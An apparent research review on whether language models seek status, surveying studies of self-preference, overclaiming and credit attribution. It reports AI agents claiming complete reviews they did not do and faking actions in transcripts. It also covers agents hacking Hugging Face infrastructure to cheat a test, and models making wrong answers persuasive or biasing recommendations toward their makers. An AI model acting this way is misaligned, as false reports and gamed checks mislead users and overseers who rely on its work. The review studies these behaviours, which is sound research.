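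These experiments did not test whether that disposition serves status, because they varied the user's traits but not the model's own standing. The café budget could be used to test this under three conditions. In the first, the user will decide from the reply whether to recommend the chatbot to other business owners. In the second, the user is about to close the account and will not discuss the reply with anyone. In the third, the user will invest their savings based on the reply. If the model praised the budget most in the first condition, concern for its reputation would be a plausible reason. The questionnaire study comes closest to this design, but recognising a test is different from having a reputation to gain or lose.

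There is also little evidence on whether assistants would still agree with users if they stood to lose something by it. Assistants gave up correct answers to agree, but nothing in the prompts suggested that agreeing would put them at a disadvantage. Users who welcome disagreement provide a rough test, since flattering them should earn less approval than correcting them. Sycophancy fell sharply with these users, as we would expect if it depended on pleasing people, but the 14 models still agreed inappropriately 14% of the time. Some of that remainder may be a fixed habit, and some may be due to gaps in training, because a model that can't identify a claim as false will agree with it whoever is asking.

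## Self-promotion, self-preference and claims of credit

Self-promotion would be better evidence than flattery that a model seeks prestige. A model might promote itself by rating itself above a rival, reporting work it hasn't done, or taking credit for somebody else's idea. Researchers have often measured self-ratings and false reports of finished work, but they have rarely tested directly whether models take credit for other people's ideas.

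### Do models prefer their own names?

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models a word-association task like those psychologists use to study people's automatic preferences. The model had to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word in a list of strongly positive and strongly negative words, such as "wonderful" and "terrible". An answer counted as favouring the model if it put the model's own name after a positive word or the rival's name after a negative one. A model with no preference would do this about half the time.

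On the companies' public chat websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured themselves in 87% to 98% of answers. But the preference disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with GPT-4o through the API, the interface that programmers use. They suspected that GPT-4o couldn't correctly identify itself there. The chat website apparently adds a hidden instruction beginning "You are ChatGPT", which the API lacks. When the researchers asked the API version which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0. They then added one line to the prompt, telling the model either its real identity or that it was the rival. The table gives the share of answers in which GPT-4o favoured GPT.

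| Condition | GPT against Claude | GPT against Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Chat website | 90% | 98% |
| API, no identity given | 51% | 53% |
| API, told it is ChatGPT | 91% | 94% |
| API, told it is the rival | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The preference moved to whichever name the model was given, though less completely for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A false identity cut its preference for Gemini over Claude from 90% to 12%, but cut its preference for Gemini over GPT only from 99% to 56%, which is close to no preference. Models also favoured Kingo, a model the researchers had invented, if the prompt said they were Kingo.

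Lehr and colleagues report very large effect sizes. Their measure is Cohen's d, which in this case is

d = (average share − 0.5) / standard deviation.

Psychologists commonly call a d of 0.8 large, and the values on the chat websites ranged from 1.1 to 5.2. The 5.2 comes from Claude, which favoured itself over GPT in 97% of answers, with a standard deviation of only about 9 percentage points. Repeated runs of one model tend to give nearly the same result, which makes d larger than it would be in a more varied sample of people, so the percentages are a better guide to the strength of the preference than a comparison with human effect sizes.

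The model might only be playing the part of ChatGPT. Lehr and colleagues argue against this because instructions to be neutral and unbiased barely weakened the preference. But those instructions leave the role in place, so I would not expect them to weaken the preference much if the model was imitating ChatGPT. Their better evidence is that models with no assigned identity still matched "me" and "myself" with positive words. People do this too, though, and a model trained on human text could have learned the association from them. In the persona account, any character the model plays would have the usual human liking for oneself.

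Liking oneself also differs from seeking prestige, which requires caring what others think. How the model sorted a list of words did not affect anyone's opinion of it, so the result doesn't show that it seeks prestige.

### Favouring the maker and its products

The preference extended to companies. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google in 98% of answers when told it was ChatGPT, and in 10% when told it was the rival. Models that identified as the fictional Kingo favoured its fictional maker, Ramp AI, so flattering training text about a real company can't fully explain the preference. Existing reputation mattered more for chief executives. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI's Sam Altman over Google's Sundar Pichai in only 38% of answers even when told it was ChatGPT, though this fell to 9% when it was told it was the rival.

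Lehr and colleagues then tested whether these associations affected advice. They posed as an executive hiring a marketing manager and described a candidate who praised one AI model and dismissed another. When assigned the identity of ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave 5.17 out of 7 to the candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to the one who praised Gemini. When assigned the identity of Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12 respectively. Other requests concerned security software and a hospital chatbot that ran on one model or the other. Across all three requests, the models significantly favoured the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons.

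Most of the differences were small, and there were exceptions. Under its own name, Gemini 2.0 Flash rated a hospital chatbot slightly safer when it ran on Claude than when it ran on Gemini. These requests also mentioned a rival, which may have suggested a story about competition. Still, a bias of a fifth of a point could decide which of two similar products a buyer chooses, and the buyer would have no way to notice it.

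Newer models may be less biased towards themselves. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether Claude models rate a transcript more highly when told that Claude wrote it. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 favoured Claude by less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. The older Haiku 4.5 showed clear favouritism, and Sonnet 4.6 fell in between. The test didn't measure whether Claude would recommend Anthropic's products to a customer.

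### Judging their own answers

Developers often use models to judge answers, including their own. A model that writes better answers than its competitors should prefer its own, so researchers test for self-preference in cases where its answer was worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a problem with this approach, which is that a judge that couldn't solve a maths problem will also struggle to recognise the right solution, and may choose a wrong one regardless of who wrote it.

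Their solution was to replace the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model. If s is the probability that the judge chooses an answer over the same better one, then

self-preference = s(own inferior answer) − s(another model's inferior answer).

Suppose a judge chooses its own wrong solution 40% of the time and another model's wrong solution 36% of the time. Only the 4-point difference is due to self-preference, so the 40% figure alone would overstate the judge's favouritism.

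Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the judges' general difficulty with the questions accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured. Half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes on a set of open-ended requests.

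| Parameters | Chose own inferior answer | Self-preference after the control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest models were close to guessing. Larger models chose their own inferior answers less often, but more of those choices reflected a real preference for their own work. In the largest model, this preference accounted for about half of the original figure.

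Familiarity could explain the remaining self-preference. Three other models decided which answers were inferior, and a judge might sincerely disagree with them. If it considers a style good, it will write that way and reward the same style in others' answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which also compares models' ratings of their own answers with independent judgements of quality, identifies writing style and post-training data as two influences on self-preference. A model would need to know that an answer was its own to seek credit for it, but not to prefer its familiar style. Anthropic's test separates these explanations because it examines the effect of the model's belief about who wrote an answer, and in the latest models that belief made little difference.

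### Reports of work that agents did not do

Software agents often exaggerate what they have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code for a payments service or a set of mathematical proofs. Every collection fitted within the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The researchers asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their review and did not pressure them to hide anything.

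The researchers checked the claims against records of what each agent had opened. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it. Even by that standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. The table shows how some agents reported those incomplete reviews.

| Model | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
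| Claude Opus 5 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| All 12 models | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that covered every file. The exact rates may not apply to other work, because the researchers used only five collections of files and designed them to be demanding.

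Overclaiming is common in ordinary work too. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of sessions, they studied claims that agents retracted after a user challenged them, and about 69% of these overstated success. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the work to the wrong repository. Users have more reason to challenge a report that overstates success than one that understates it, so the 69% figure may exaggerate how one-sided the errors are.

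*AgentSWE* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing agents' final reports with the record whether or not anyone complained. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which had claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. Random mistakes should sometimes understate what an agent did, so this pattern seems to favour a motive as the explanation.

However, honest mistakes could produce the same pattern. An agent that wrongly thinks it has finished will stop and report success, so its mistake reaches the user. If it wrongly thinks it has more to do, it will keep working and probably discover the mistake before it reports anything.

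### Error, reward or reputation?

Poor self-knowledge doesn't explain overclaiming very well, since the agents' own records contained the evidence against their claims. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra guidance about common kinds of false claim and had it check the same records. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims. Without the guidance it caught only 60%, so a model can have the evidence and still miss the problem. Agents may also pass on other agents' mistakes. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can repeat claims from its subagents, the helpers it delegates work to, without checking them.

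Reward for completed tasks is a better explanation. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a finished review and 0.4 for an honest report of a partial one. An agent that falsely claims to have finished gets 1 point if the grader believes it and 0 if not, so the false claim has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of detection is below 60%. Smyth and colleagues also suggest that overclaiming could arise without any reward for false claims. If training tasks were so easy that models always finished them, training would have included no cases where saying a task was finished differed from finishing it.

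OpenAI attributed its earlier o3 model's false claims to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It reported reducing such claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models for admitting failure. When the later GPT-5.6 models left a review incomplete, they still claimed to have completed it in 48% of runs, and in 94% they either made that claim or did not mention the gap. Any habit of admitting failure may not have carried over to long tasks that are possible but tedious.

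None of these explanations requires a model to care about its reputation, and overclaiming is a poor way to protect a reputation if users check the work. In sessions where users challenged a claim, 40% of their messages expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in other sessions. A model that managed its reputation well would exaggerate less when it expected users to check its work, but neither study tested whether agents do this.

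### Making wrong answers convincing

Training on human ratings can also make a model seem more competent without improving its answers. In a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, summarised in *The Policy Cliff* (2025), training on human preferences made a model better at convincing evaluators, who thought it had improved at its tasks more than it had.

A simple formula shows why. If a model is right with probability p, and judges accept right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, its chance of acceptance is

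pa + (1 − p)b.

Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time, and that 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong answers are accepted. Its overall acceptance rate is then 70%. If it makes its wrong answers more persuasive, so that 70% of them are accepted, the overall rate rises to 82%. To achieve the same gain honestly, it would have to raise its accuracy from 60% to 84%. Training rewards both improvements equally, and persuasion may be much easier to learn.

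Yang and colleagues describe an assistant, trained with a method called SALMON, that learned to add remarks calling its own answers helpful or perfect. Its developers had to add a rule against judging its own performance. This comes closest to open boasting in this research, but the self-praise depended on a judge that rewarded it. In another experiment, a fixed persuasive reply that ignored the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

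Agents can also tamper with the records of their work. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into how OpenAI agents hacked the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their records, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked actions. The agents were managing how their work looked to get a better score, and nothing in this account suggests that they wanted respect.

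### Dividing credit and blame

People tend to claim more credit for a group's successes than blame for its failures. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested whether 800 agents, all copies of Llama 3.3 70B, do the same. The agents gathered food in pairs, and each agent chose one of nine locations. Locations with more food carried a greater risk from a predator. The pair went to the midpoint of its members' choices and shared the result equally. Each agent then rated its own responsibility from 0 to 1, as credit after a success or blame after an attack.

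On average, the agents rated their responsibility 0.031 higher after successes than after attacks, compared with 0.081 higher among 764 people who had done the same task. So the agents showed a self-serving bias, but a much weaker one than people did. Claiming credit brought no extra food, which makes a practical motive less likely. The model may have learned a weak version of this human bias from text. The result comes from a single model, prompted to adopt different attitudes to risk.

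How often models accept blame depends on who else could be at fault. Li, Wu and colleagues wrote 200 cases for *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) in which either an agent's mistake or an outside cause, such as vague instructions, could explain a failure. Half involved an agent and a human user, and half involved two agents. Each model judged every case twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside reviewer. The table, calculated from their results, shows how often the models blamed an outside cause.

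| Model | With a user, as the agent | With a user, as reviewer | With another agent, as the agent | With another agent, as reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 1% | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 6% | 57% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15% | 4% | 61% | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45% | 20% | 65% | 39% |

Every model shifted blame outwards when it played the agent, as people do. But GPT-5.1 almost never blamed the user, even in that role. This looks more like deference to users than a defence of its own standing. The comparison between users and agents isn't exact, because the two sets contained different failures, and the agents may have been more clearly at fault in one set. The models also hadn't done the work they were judging, so the study measures how they play a role.

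An apparent self-serving bias can have another cause. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) reports an experiment in which a fault entered a chain of agents belonging to different companies, and the agents had to trace where it began. With six companies, GPT agents were right 37.2% of the time if the fault began in another company, but only 6.1% of the time if it began in their own. The difference came from their position in the chain. The agent where the fault entered saw it in its incoming material and blamed whoever came before it. When the researchers compared agents in the same positions, accuracy was nearly the same with or without company boundaries.

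### Do models disclose the help they received?

A model can also take credit by presenting a borrowed answer as its own. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models correctly report what their answers relied on. A user asked a question and suggested an answer, and the model had to end its reply by naming any information it had depended on. The researchers then removed the suggestion and asked the question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four repeats.

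They scored each model by its balanced accuracy, the average of how often it credited influential suggestions and how often it correctly left out those that made no difference. Guessing gives 0.50, and the 11 leading models they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited influential suggestions only 1% to 31% of the time. When a model leaves out an influential suggestion, it would look to a user as though the model had reached the answer independently.

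A desire for credit doesn't explain the other two models' results. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71% of influential suggestions, but it also credited users in 65% of cases where their suggestion had made no difference, so it often gave away credit it had earned. Its balanced accuracy was 0.53. GPT-5.5 did better, with corresponding rates of 55% and 23%. Leaving out a suggestion isn't always self-serving either, because a model that doesn't mention a wrong suggestion takes the blame for the user's mistake.

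Poor self-knowledge is a much stronger explanation here than it was for overclaiming. An agent can check its records to see whether it opened a file, but no record contains the answer it would have given without a suggestion. Training can help a lot. Zhou and colleagues corrected only the final statement in each of Qwen3-8B's replies, where it said what it had relied on, and then trained it on those replies. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86. A copy trained on shuffled corrections stayed at chance, so the improvement didn't come from learning the format.

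Another version learned to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, which users don't see. It scored 0.74 there but only 0.50 in its final answer. The gap may simply reflect training that taught the model to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning and not in its answer, although a person who privately admitted getting help and then left it out of a report would seem to be hiding it.

### Applying the four tests

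The table shows how these behaviours fare on the four tests for a disposition to seek status.

| Behaviour | Without an assigned role | Across tasks | Varies with standing | Persists at a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring its own name or maker | Partly, as the prompts named a rival | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Favouring its own answers | No, as the model acts as a judge | In some models | Not tested | Not tested |
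| Overclaiming | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Self-serving credit and blame | No, as prompts set roles or attitudes | Mixed results | Not tested | Not tested |
| Not disclosing a user's help | Yes | Tested only on factual questions | Not tested | Not tested |

Overclaiming comes closest to meeting the criteria. It appears in response to plain requests, in both real and experimental work, and in models from several companies. These results are good evidence that models are disposed to overclaim, but not that they are disposed to seek prestige, because none of the experiments varied how much the model could gain in reputation.

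### An experiment to separate credit seeking from error

Agents often act on other people's ideas, including bad ones. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added plausible but wrong user suggestions to a range of tasks. On one set of command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Researchers could use cases like these, along with cases where the advice was good, to test whether an agent is honest about where an idea came from.

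Suppose a model and another agent are repairing a payment system that sometimes charges customers twice. Researchers prepare two logs of the work that differ only in whether the decisive idea appears under the model's name or the other agent's. They also prepare two versions of the system, so that the same repair passes the final check in one and fails in the other. The model sees one log and the result, then writes an ordinary report for the team. The prompt doesn't mention credit. Readers who don't know which log or result the model saw record whether the report presents the idea as the model's own.

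The table shows what two explanations might predict, using invented numbers.

| Whose idea it was | Result | Claims the idea, if the cause is error | Claims the idea, if it seeks credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague's | Success | 15% | 35% |
| Colleague's | Failure | 15% | 5% |
| Model's | Success | 85% | 95% |
| Model's | Failure | 85% | 60% |

A model that misreads the log will make mistakes whether or not the repair worked, while one that seeks credit will claim its colleague's idea after a success and disown its own after a failure. Comparing the false claims made after successes with those made after failures is therefore more informative than counting the total.

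The researchers would also give the log to a copy of the model that took no part, with neutral names for the two agents. If that copy made the same errors, the errors would come from a general assumption about who deserves credit, not from self-interest.

A self-serving pattern could still be a habit copied from human text. To test whether the model is concerned with its standing, the researchers would vary how the report is used. In one condition the team will use it to choose which agent leads the next project, in another they will archive it, and in a third they will use it to set customer refunds. The researchers would then tell the model that the team will assign whoever had the idea to help with its next task, so claiming the colleague's idea would lose it some useful help. If the model still claimed such ideas mainly when the report affected who would lead, a desire for credit would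 be a much more plausible explanation than error or habit.

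## How models behave when rank is at stake

Most experiments on self-promotion gave models no rank to gain or defend. In other experiments, researchers told models that they were senior or junior, showed them a rival with a better score, or asked how much they would like power. These experiments come closer to testing for a desire for status, but many of the prompts also suggest how a model in that position should behave.

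### Senior and junior copies of one model

In 1972, Berger and colleagues misled pairs of Air Force personnel about each other's rank. Each person judged whether a pattern contained more black or more white, saw the partner's answer, and then answered again. People switched to their partner's answer more often when they believed the partner outranked them, although military rank has nothing to do with judging patterns.

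Emilio Barkett's master's thesis, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, adapts this experiment. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, read the same film review and rated how positive it was from 0 to 1. Each copy then learned about its partner, saw both ratings and could change its own. Barkett counted a copy as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's by more than 0.01. In the main condition, the prompts described one copy as the "senior expert and team leader" and the other as a "junior trainee". Barkett also paired GPT-4.1-nano with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. The table gives deference rates over about 500 trials per row.

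| Pair | Titles | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | First senior, second junior | 24% | 59% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | Equal | 43% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5 | First senior, second junior | 37% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5 | First junior, second senior | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5 | Equal | 76% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5 | None | 76% | 75% |

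Among identical copies of a model, a senior title lowered deference by 18 percentage points compared with equal titles, and a junior title raised it by 15. But when the weaker model got the senior title, both models deferred about as often as they did without titles. Barkett concludes that differences in capability override titles.

The results for equal titles make that conclusion doubtful. If the models were responding to capability, GPT-4.1-nano should have deferred less than GPT-3.5, yet their rates were almost the same. A simpler explanation is that a model can defer only when the two ratings differ, and different models probably disagreed more often than two copies of one model, so they had more chances to defer. GPT-3.5 may also be bad at acting out a role, since its deference hardly changed under any title. The experiment included only one weaker model, so it isn't possible to tell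 these explanations apart.

In an earlier pilot, the prompts described each copy's credentials and expertise without saying who was in charge. The gap in deference was only 6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.23). The 35-point gap appeared after Barkett rewrote the prompts to say whose judgement should take precedence. Barkett interprets this as the models following instructions. That seems right, because telling a trainee to give an expert's view significant weight is very close to telling it to defer.

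Because neither copy could win or lose its title, the experiment measures how models respond to a rank they have been given, not whether they try to gain one. A test of status seeking would have to let the copies choose a leader themselves and record whether either one argued for the job when its partner was better at the task.

### Bosses and subordinates

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave models roles in longer conversations. The roles came from 14 pairs of jobs, including principal and teacher, head chef and sous-chef, and bishop and priest. Human annotators agreed that nearly all the pairs differed in rank. Each role included a short description of a person, such as a middle-school teacher who likes to teach maths creatively.

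The researchers had the characters work together on a task and counted their pronouns, to see whether bosses said "I" less and "we" more, as people of higher rank tend to. In a separate test, one character tried to change the other's mind, starting from arguments in a collection of persuasive dialogues, and GPT-5 judged whether the attempt had succeeded. The table gives pronouns as a percentage of all words, where "I" includes "me" and "my", and "we" includes "us" and "our".

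| Model | "I": subordinate, boss | "We": subordinate, boss | Success at persuading: subordinate, boss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.08, 2.02 | 3.91, 4.07 | 20.5%, 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.48, 2.39 | 4.13, 4.30 | 16.9%, 18.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.23, 0.23 | 0.80, 0.79 | 25.0%, 30.9% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.35, 0.36 | 1.30, 1.34 | 18.3%, 24.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.32, 1.66 | 2.94, 3.66 | 19.5%, 23.2% |
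| GPT-5 | 1.15, 0.77 | 3.15, 3.71 | 15.7%, 18.2% |

Four of the six models used pronouns as people do, and the pattern was by far the strongest in the two GPT models. Bosses were more persuasive than subordinates in every model. But Qwen and Phi, which showed no difference in pronouns, had some of the largest gaps in persuasion. If a single sense of its own rank shaped everything a model did, we would expect the two effects to rise and fall together. These results look more like separate habits learned from text, though pronouns mainly reflect how the boss talks and persuasion depends heavily on how the subordinate responds.

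Vijjini and colleagues also measured whether characters adapted their style to their partner's. For eight kinds of common word, such as articles and prepositions, they checked whether a character's usage was closer to the norm for its partner's job than to the norm for its own. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* reports that subordinates adapted more, but the difference was not statistically significant. The GPT models adapted on about four of the eight, which is what chance would produce.

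Subordinates were also somewhat more willing than bosses to go along with unsafe requests from the other character.

Training on human preferences made little difference. The researchers compared versions of Mistral 7B and OLMo 32B from before and after this stage and found no significant change, except that the effect on pronoun use grew slightly stronger. They infer that the response to rank comes mainly from pretraining and the conversation itself. However, the earlier versions had already been trained on example answers, so the comparison shows only that the effects don't require preference training, and can't separate the influence of pretraining from that of the examples.

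When the researchers told GPT-5 to show no bias towards authority, its bosses persuaded others 1.8% of the time and its subordinates 1.6%. The gap closed because persuasion almost never worked any more. A person who had stopped caring about rank would still find some arguments convincing, so GPT-5 seems to have been acting out the instruction rather than weighing the arguments fairly.

Vijjini summarized the main result for PsyPost by saying that a chatbot told it is the boss "starts talking like a boss" (Dolan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations*). That is a fair summary, and it describes role-play. The researchers assigned each character its rank before the conversation and didn't measure whether any character tried to raise it. The persuasion results also don't show whether bosses argued harder or subordinates gave in more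 easily.

### Giving up points to stay ahead

People who want status sometimes accept less for themselves if it means a rival gets even less. *neuralFOMO* (Pungalia, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models for this kind of envy. Each model was told that it was in an evaluation scored out of 100 and could choose some of its own points. Its choice would also affect another model's score. The test used three games, each with four options. The table gives the model's own points, followed by its rival's.

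| Option | Constant-gap game | Increasing-gap game | Decreasing-gap game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 7 | 5, 7 | 5, 9 |
| B | 4, 2 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| C | 1, −1 | 2, −2 | 1, −2 |
| D | −3, −5 | −1, −6 | −3, −4 |

After its first choice, the model was told that its rival was ahead or behind by a small or large amount, and the model could change its choice. It was then told what the rival had supposedly chosen and could change its choice again.

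The paper wrongly says that in the increasing-gap game, a model that earns more for itself also gains a bigger lead. In the printed payoffs, higher earnings mostly come with a smaller lead. Moving from B to D, for example, lowers the model's payoff by 5 points and widens its lead from 3 to 5. This game is the most useful of the three because a model has to give up points to get a bigger lead.

Suppose a model values each option at

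own points + k × (own points − rival's points),

where k is how much it cares about a point of lead compared with a point of its own. In the increasing-gap game, option A is worth 5 − 2k, B is worth 4 + 3k, C is worth 2 + 4k and D is worth −1 + 5k. The model should choose A if k is below 0.2, B if it is between 0.2 and 2, C between 2 and 3, and D above 3. So B takes only a mild interest in being ahead, while D takes an extreme one. In the other two games, C and D are never the best choice for any positive k, because B gives more points and a lead at least as large.

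The models behaved very differently.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | Chose A throughout the decreasing-gap game, ignoring the rival's score |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 | Chose B throughout the constant-gap and increasing-gap games, citing ethics |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Also kept to B in those games, calling it fair |
| GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Switched depending on the rival's score and choice |
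| Llama 4 Maverick | Moved from B to C to D when behind in the increasing-gap and decreasing-gap games |
| Qwen-3 | Switched from A to C in a published example from the constant-gap game |

Pungalia and colleagues call Mistral cooperative, but say that Claude's ethical language may hide a competitive disposition. Both models kept choosing B, so the difference lies in how the researchers interpreted the models' explanations. A model that took the prompt at face value would also choose B, because doing well in an evaluation usually means doing well compared with others.

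Llama's choices are the best evidence of something stronger. In the increasing-gap game, it ended up sacrificing 5 points to increase its lead by 2. But it also chose D in the decreasing-gap game, which gave it 7 fewer points and a smaller lead than B would have. It justified this by noting that the other model would lose more points than it did, which is true of D but ignores the better result B offered. Qwen made a similar choice when it dropped from 5 points to 1 to get ahead, although B would have given it the same lead and 4 points. Neither pattern looks like an efficient pursuit of rank. The models may have wanted to hurt their rivals, or they may have been bad at comparing the options.

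The researchers also gave the models seven imaginary workplace scenes in which a colleague took the credit for a project, became the model's boss or earned more. After each scene, the model rated its envy and other feelings from 1 to 5. For Grok and Llama, these answers were a poor guide to how they played. Grok, which had ignored its rival's score in the decreasing-gap game, reported some of the strongest envy (0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1). Llama, the most destructive player, came across as the most empathetic and collaborative colleague.

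Another problem with the ratings is that the models may simply have reported the feelings that the researchers seemed to expect. The prompts told them to be "authentic, not corporate" and not to deny negative feelings. Envy ratings fell by an average of 2.17 points between the first scene, where the colleagues were treated equally, and the last, where the model got a leadership post. Since the scale starts at 1, the models must have reported envy of at least 3.17 on average in the first scene, when they had nothing to be envious of.

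### What models say they want

A less leading approach is to offer a model many pairs of outcomes and see which it prefers. In 2025, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering*, did this for 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked about each pair 20 times and in both orders. They then gave each outcome x an average value μₓ and a variance σₓ², chosen so that the formula

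P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

fitted the model's choices as closely as possible. Φ converts the result into a probability. If two outcomes differ in value by 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, for example, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time. For GPT-4o, values fitted in this way correctly predicted 92% of choices that the researchers had held back.

The researchers scored each outcome by how much personal power it would give an AI, with separate scores for coercive and non-coercive power. They then checked whether models preferred the outcomes that scored higher. Most models moderately preferred outcomes that gave them non-coercive power, and this preference was no stronger in more capable models. More capable models tended to strongly disfavour coercive power, though a few still favoured it.

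This only loosely fits the expectation that an assistant would prefer prestige to dominance. Non-coercive power is a broader category than prestige, and models could favour it because it is useful for other things. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also unenthusiastic about gaining influence, so a preference for power doesn't appear in every list of options. Models may reject coercion only because they recognise what the question is testing, as they seem to with personality questionnaires.

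Mazeika and colleagues argue that these values guide behaviour, because the largest models chose their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time when answering open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. But naming a painting is still only a stated preference, and the model gives up nothing by stating it.

### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

People usually work harder to get a promotion they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models also work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They first measured which policies seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, preferred and which lives they preferred to save. The models then entered writing competitions. In one, a model wrote an essay about bike lanes after learning that a sponsor would pay for a project to save 60 giant pandas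 if the essay won. A panel of other models compared the essays without knowing about the sponsor.

The table shows how often the judges preferred the first version of the prompt over the second. A figure of 50% means the change had no effect.

| Comparison | First version won |
|---|---|
| Prize the model prefers, against one it doesn't | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a great effort, against none | 76.8% |
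| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize, against no prize | 40.5% |

The models could clearly write better when told to, but they didn't do so for prizes they preferred, even when the gap between the two prizes was larger. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a shorter account of the work, reports that even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better writing than no prize at all.

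A reader objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful prizes made the models write worse in the same kind of prompt, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. This is a reasonable answer, though training to avoid helping with harm could affect a model's writing even if the model didn't believe the scenario.

Other research does link models' self-reports to their behavior. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The models rated explaining code high and counting to a billion low. When offered two tasks in a separate session, they tended to choose the one they had rated higher. Their ratings also correlated modestly with how well they performed (r = 0.33 to 0.41).

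*Do LLMs Have Desires?* answers that a model's rating may partly be a forecast of how well it will do a task. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the prize, which makes theirs the better test of motivation. The results of Nahum and colleagues are also less of a contradiction than they seem. Promising a model $1,000 made it report more motivation and choose the paid task more often. Encouraging prompts did not consistently improve its work, but telling it a task was meaningless did make the work worse.

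None of the prizes in Zhou and Ackerman's main experiment involved rank, so models might still work harder for status than for those prizes. The nearest evidence comes from an early attempt to improve performance with a prompt that told models they were competing for a prestigious international award and that their professional reputation depended on the result. Their scores on science, mathematics and programming tests did not improve, although some kinds of writing did. The prompt also called the models world-class and told them to give their best effort, both of which improve writing without any mention of reputation.

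Researchers could adapt the competition to test whether models want rank. In one version, the winner would lead a group of agents on the next project. In another, a different agent would lead and the winner would get extra computing time for its own work. A third version would offer no prize. The judges would see only the essays, as before. If models wrote better essays when the prize was leadership than when it was computing time, without being told to try harder, that would be far stronger evidence of a wish for rank than a stated preference for power.

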